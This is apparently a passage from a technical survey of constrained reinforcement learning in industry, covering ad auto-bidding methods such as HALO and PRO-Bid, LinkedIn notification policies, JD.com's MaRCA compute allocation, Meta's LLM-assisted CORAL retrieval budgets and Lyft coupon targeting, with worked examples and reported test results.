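The usual strategy is to bid β times the estimated value. A higher β wins more auctions but generally lowers the return. Dong and colleagues prove that one well-chosen β, held for the rest of the day, falls short of the best possible total by less than the value of a single opportunity. Nobody knows in advance which β that is, so bidding systems revise it through the day. HALO learns to choose it from past auctions:

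1. Pick a β at random and calculate what it would have spent and earned over the rest of a recorded day.
2. Treat the amount spent as if it had been the budget. For that budget, this β was the right choice.
3. Repeat with other values of β and other starting times.
4. Train a network to draw two curves for the current situation. One gives the β that would use up any remaining budget, and the other gives the value it would earn.

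The second step makes every trial useful, including those that overspent the original budget. In use, HALO reads β from the first curve, then checks whether

value so far + predicted future value ≥ r × (spending so far + planned spending)

If not, it reduces its planned spending until the condition holds or it reaches a maximum number of attempts.

Dong and colleagues tested HALO offline on AuctionNet, a public dataset of advertising auctions, using 14 days of data for training and 7 for testing, and report no live test. The table shows results at the normal budget. The first column of figures comes from tests with only a budget limit, and the other two come from tests that also had a required return. Sales count only if the campaign met that return.

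| Method | Budget used | Required return met | Average sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALO | 99.2% | 93.8% | 31.4 |
| Imitation of recorded bids | 44.8% | 93.8% | 23.2 |
| USCB, a reinforcement learning method | 51.0% | 93.8% | 23.5 |
| Decision Transformer | 69.2% | 85.4% | 28.5 |
| PID controller | 57.2% | 72.9% | 13.1 |

HALO used an average of about 99% of the budget at every level tested, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the normal budget. This measures efficiency, which matters because a method could stay within budget by spending nothing. The average doesn't by itself show that every campaign stayed within its limit.

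HALO had a clear advantage in sales, but it met the required return in 92% to 94% of cases, no more often than simple imitation. USCB sometimes met it more often, reaching 98% at two budget levels. All the published rates are multiples of 1/48, so the gap between 94% and 98% is two cases in 48.

### Why a bad morning is hard to repair

An advertiser might have $100 for the day and require $2 of sales per dollar spent. If the campaign has spent $60 by noon and sold $90 worth of goods, it is $30 short of the required $120. If advertisements bring in $2.50 per dollar for the rest of the day, each dollar makes up 50 cents of the shortfall. Making up the full $30 would take $60, but only $40 is left.

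Lower bids don't necessarily help, because they buy fewer advertisements. If the campaign could find only $10 worth of advertisements that returned $4 per dollar, they would make up $20 of the shortfall. If the campaign stopped bidding, its return would stay at 1.5. A cap keeps spending within $100 in all of these cases, but it can't bring the return back to 2.

A bidding system therefore has to bid cautiously from the start. In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, HALO lowered its bids early in the day and finished at 102% of the required return, while imitation finished at 93% and IQL, an offline reinforcement learning method, at 77%. Even an early correction relies on a forecast, because the platform pays for an advertisement before it knows whether the user will buy anything.

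*PRO-Bid* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba and two universities, gives the policy two running totals: the sales still needed and the money left. If an advertiser has $100 and wants to pay at most $10 per sale, the totals start at 10 sales and $100. After four sales for $60, they are 6 sales and $40, so the remaining sales can cost an average of only $6.67 each. A policy that observed only the sales still needed couldn't tell this situation from one with $60 left.

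In offline tests on AuctionNet, PRO-Bid's average cost per sale was 14% below the target, but the cost exceeded the target in 23% of episodes, the lowest rate among the nine methods compared. Without the running total of money, the rate was 29%. The paper calls the target a hard constraint, but it was soft in these tests because the benchmark only reduces the score of a campaign that exceeds it, dividing the campaign's value by the square of its cost relative to the target. A campaign that costs 10% too much per sale but wins 25% more value therefore scores about 3% higher than one that meets the target.

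Wu and colleagues also ran a seven-day live test against the platform's existing reinforcement learning system. The value of goods sold rose by 7.07% and the rate at which campaigns met their constraints rose by 6.18%. The rate itself is confidential, so the live campaigns may still have often failed to meet their constraints.

All of this training uses recorded data, because a policy that experimented in live auctions would spend advertisers' money. Wu and colleagues cite Meta's 2024 work on production bidding policies as another example of learning from bidding logs.

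### Planning the day's spending

Pacing controllers spread a budget over time. The simplest kind compares actual spending with a schedule, then raises bids if the campaign is behind and lowers them if it is ahead. In *An Adaptable Budget Planner for Enhancing Budget-Constrained Auto-Bidding in Online Advertising*, Duan, Huo and colleagues (2025) left the bidding to an existing system and used PPO to train a policy, ABPlanner, to write the schedule. ABPlanner divides the budget among the 24 hours of the day and revises the plan each day, using the spending and results of earlier days.

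A separate calculation replaces any plan that exceeds the budget with the nearest one that fits, so the policy doesn't have to learn the limit. Suppose a $100 budget covers three periods and the policy proposes spending $55, $40 and $20, a total of $115. The nearest plan that fits cuts $5 from each period, leaving $50, $35 and $15.

Alibaba tested ABPlanner live with 1,000 advertisers over six days. It improved most measures, and sales rose consistently from the fourth day. The test measured the policy together with hand-written rules that limited how far the policy could change a plan, especially for small budgets, and ruled out extreme plans. The live bidding system used the plan only as a reference for how fast to spend, so a valid plan didn't guarantee that the campaign would follow it.

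### LinkedIn's notifications in 2022

LinkedIn's learned policies had a penalty in their reward for each notification sent but no fixed budget, although an app can count notifications as exactly as money. *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports a live test of two such policies against the existing system, which sent a notification when its predicted benefit exceeded a threshold. A session is a visit to the site.

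| Change from the existing system | Ordinary training | Conservative training |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications sent | +7.72% | −1.73% |
| Sessions | not significant | +0.24% |
| Weekly active users | −0.69% | +0.18% |
| Click rate on notifications | −7.79% | +2.26% |

Both policies learned from one week of recorded decisions. Ordinary training tends to overestimate actions that are rare in the data, since the policy can't try them and discover the error. Conservative training adds a penalty to the critic's loss:

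log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action)

where Q(s, a) is the estimated future reward of action a in state s. Suppose the old system held a notification back and the critic values that choice at 1. If the critic values sending at 1.5, the penalty is 0.97. If it values sending at 0.5, the penalty is 0.47. The critic therefore needs good evidence before it rates an action above the recorded one.

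The penalty applies to optimistic estimates, not notifications, so it doesn't guarantee that the policy will send fewer of them. In offline evaluation, most of the conservatively trained policies appeared to send 5% to 25% more notifications than the existing system. But the offline method tended to overestimate, and the policy chosen for the live test sent fewer. LinkedIn then rolled out that policy to all users.

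*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* reports another live test from the same period, on when to send non-urgent notifications. The reward counted only visits to the site, with no penalty for sending more notifications. Even so, the policy sent 3.49% fewer notifications over a week, sessions rose by 0.30% and users unfollowed notifications 4.37% less often. The discount factor may explain this, because it gives weight to later visits that an annoyed user would not make. But offline training didn't reliably produce good policies, as only 38 of 128 policies trained in a simulation earned more reward than the policy that had collected the data.

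These tests are four years old. Douyin's 2026 system, described at the start, has no fixed budget either, but its separate filter enforces hard rules. Similarly, a counter could have enforced a daily limit on either LinkedIn policy.

### Computing power at JD.com

A limit on computing power applies at each moment. If servers are idle at 4 a.m., a platform can't save their unused capacity for the evening. The important state variable is therefore the current load, not a remaining total.

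Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *MaRCA*, describe how the Chinese retailer JD.com allocates computing power among requests for advertisements. For each request, the system chooses which sources to search, which models to run and how many candidates to consider. More processing may find a better advertisement, but it leaves less capacity for other requests. MaRCA separates the problem into three parts:

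1. A learned model estimates the revenue Q(s, a) from each combination of choices.
2. A second model, based on load tests, estimates the computing cost C(s, a).
3. A controller sets the price λ, and the system picks the combination with the highest Q(s, a) − λC(s, a).

Engineers measure the processor time each request uses by sending test requests at a fixed rate and recording how busy the processors are. If 10 machines with 32 cores each are half busy at 1,600 requests per second, each request takes 0.1 seconds of one core's time.

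Like some of the driving systems, the controller uses model predictive control to forecast traffic and plan the price over the next ten steps. A feedback controller changes the price only after the load has changed. In offline tests, the predictive controller used 95.3% of capacity, compared with 92.3% for the feedback controller. Its average use above the limit was also lower, at 0.64% of capacity compared with 2.91%.

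The predictive controller is penalised for missing the capacity target but can still exceed it, so the limit is soft. The 0.64% average could also come from a load 64% above capacity for 1% of the time. The cost estimate also accounts for "elastic degradation", a fallback for surges that can switch off heavy models or shorten the list of results.

JD.com compared several versions in a four-week live test. The table shows revenue relative to fixed allocation rules. DCAF is an earlier method based on optimisation, and RL-MPCA is an earlier one based on reinforcement learning.

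| System | Revenue |
|---|---|
| DCAF | +3.67% |
| RL-MPCA | +12.16% |
| MaRCA with a feedback controller | +14.93% |
| MaRCA with the predictive controller | +16.67% |

The last two rows use the same learned revenue model, so the predictive controller accounts for the final 1.74 percentage points of the gain. MaRCA already achieved most of the gain with the feedback controller. RL-MPCA also adjusts its price by feedback, so the 2.77-point gap between it and the feedback version of MaRCA mainly reflects their different learned models. After the test, JD.com moved all its traffic to MaRCA, which handles hundreds of billions of requests a day.

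### A fixed retrieval budget at Meta

Before a recommender ranks videos, it gathers candidates from several sources, such as videos similar to those the user has watched. Engineers usually fix how many candidates each source may supply and seldom revise these limits. In *CORAL*, Azhar, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a large language model to adjust them at Meta. Every three days, the model reviews how well each source performed and the effects of its own earlier changes, then proposes a new allocation. The model's parameters never change, so this method is an alternative to constrained reinforcement learning, not an example of it.

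A numerical optimiser, not the language model, enforces the budget. If a proposal exceeds the budget, the optimiser replaces it with the nearest allocation that fits, much as in ABPlanner. The total number of candidates is known before the change goes live, so this hard constraint holds however poor the proposal is.

Using the budget well took longer. In live tests, the first proposal slightly increased watch time but not sessions. The second shifted the budget too aggressively and had no significant effect. After several more cycles, sessions rose by 0.16% and watch time by 0.15% at no extra serving cost. A separate allocation for new users with little history raised their sessions by 0.23%. Azhar and colleagues didn't test the optimiser without the language model, so it's unclear how much the language model contributed.

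On another service, the same system set how much processing each group of users got. The first round saved millions of dollars a year. The second extended the change to more groups and increased the savings by 44%, with no significant change in engagement. The optimiser's guarantee that the limit will hold depends on how accurately the running cost of each treatment was measured.

### Coupons at Lyft

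In *Next Best Action*, Ramachandiran, Li and colleagues (2026) at the ride-hailing company Lyft apply the full CMDP to coupons in a study of past data. The study divides riders into eight groups by how recently and how often they ride and how much they spend. Each week, the policy decides whether to give a rider a coupon. The reward is the business value of that week's rides, and the constraint limits the rate at which Lyft gives out coupons.

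The problem has only eight states and two actions, so a linear program can solve it exactly, without a neural network or a slowly adjusted multiplier. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reports that in simulations, exact methods generally match or beat learning from samples where they are feasible. The linear program also directly calculates the long-term value that one more unit of spending would add.

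The hard part is estimating a coupon's effect. Suppose half the riders in a group commute and spend $30 a week, and the others spend $10. Suppose also that the old system gave coupons to 80% of commuters and 20% of the others, and that the coupons had no effect. Riders with coupons would still average $26 and those without $14, so coupons would seem to add $12. Ramachandiran and colleagues correct for this by dividing each record's weight by the probability that the old system would make the choice it did. A commuter with a coupon then has a weight of 1.25, and another rider with a coupon has a weight of 5. Both averages become $20, and the false effect disappears. The correction works only if the data include whatever influenced the old system's choices.

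The resulting policy moved some coupons from Lyft's best customers to new riders and to valuable ones who had stopped riding. With the same cap on coupons, its estimated long-term value was 19% higher than the old policy's and 8% higher than that of a policy that maximised immediate reward. The team trained it on 52 weeks of data and evaluated it on a model built from the following 16 weeks, but didn't test it on live riders.

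The linear program also limits only average spending over the predicted future. With the discount of 0.9 per week that Lyft used, the first ten weeks have about 65% of the weight, so later spending counts for less. If more riders than predicted move into groups that get many coupons, the policy will exceed its budget even if it follows the solution exactly. A live version would need a counter to stop coupons when the money runs out. It would also need to update the price it places on coupon spending, so that riders late in the week don't lose out because others came first.
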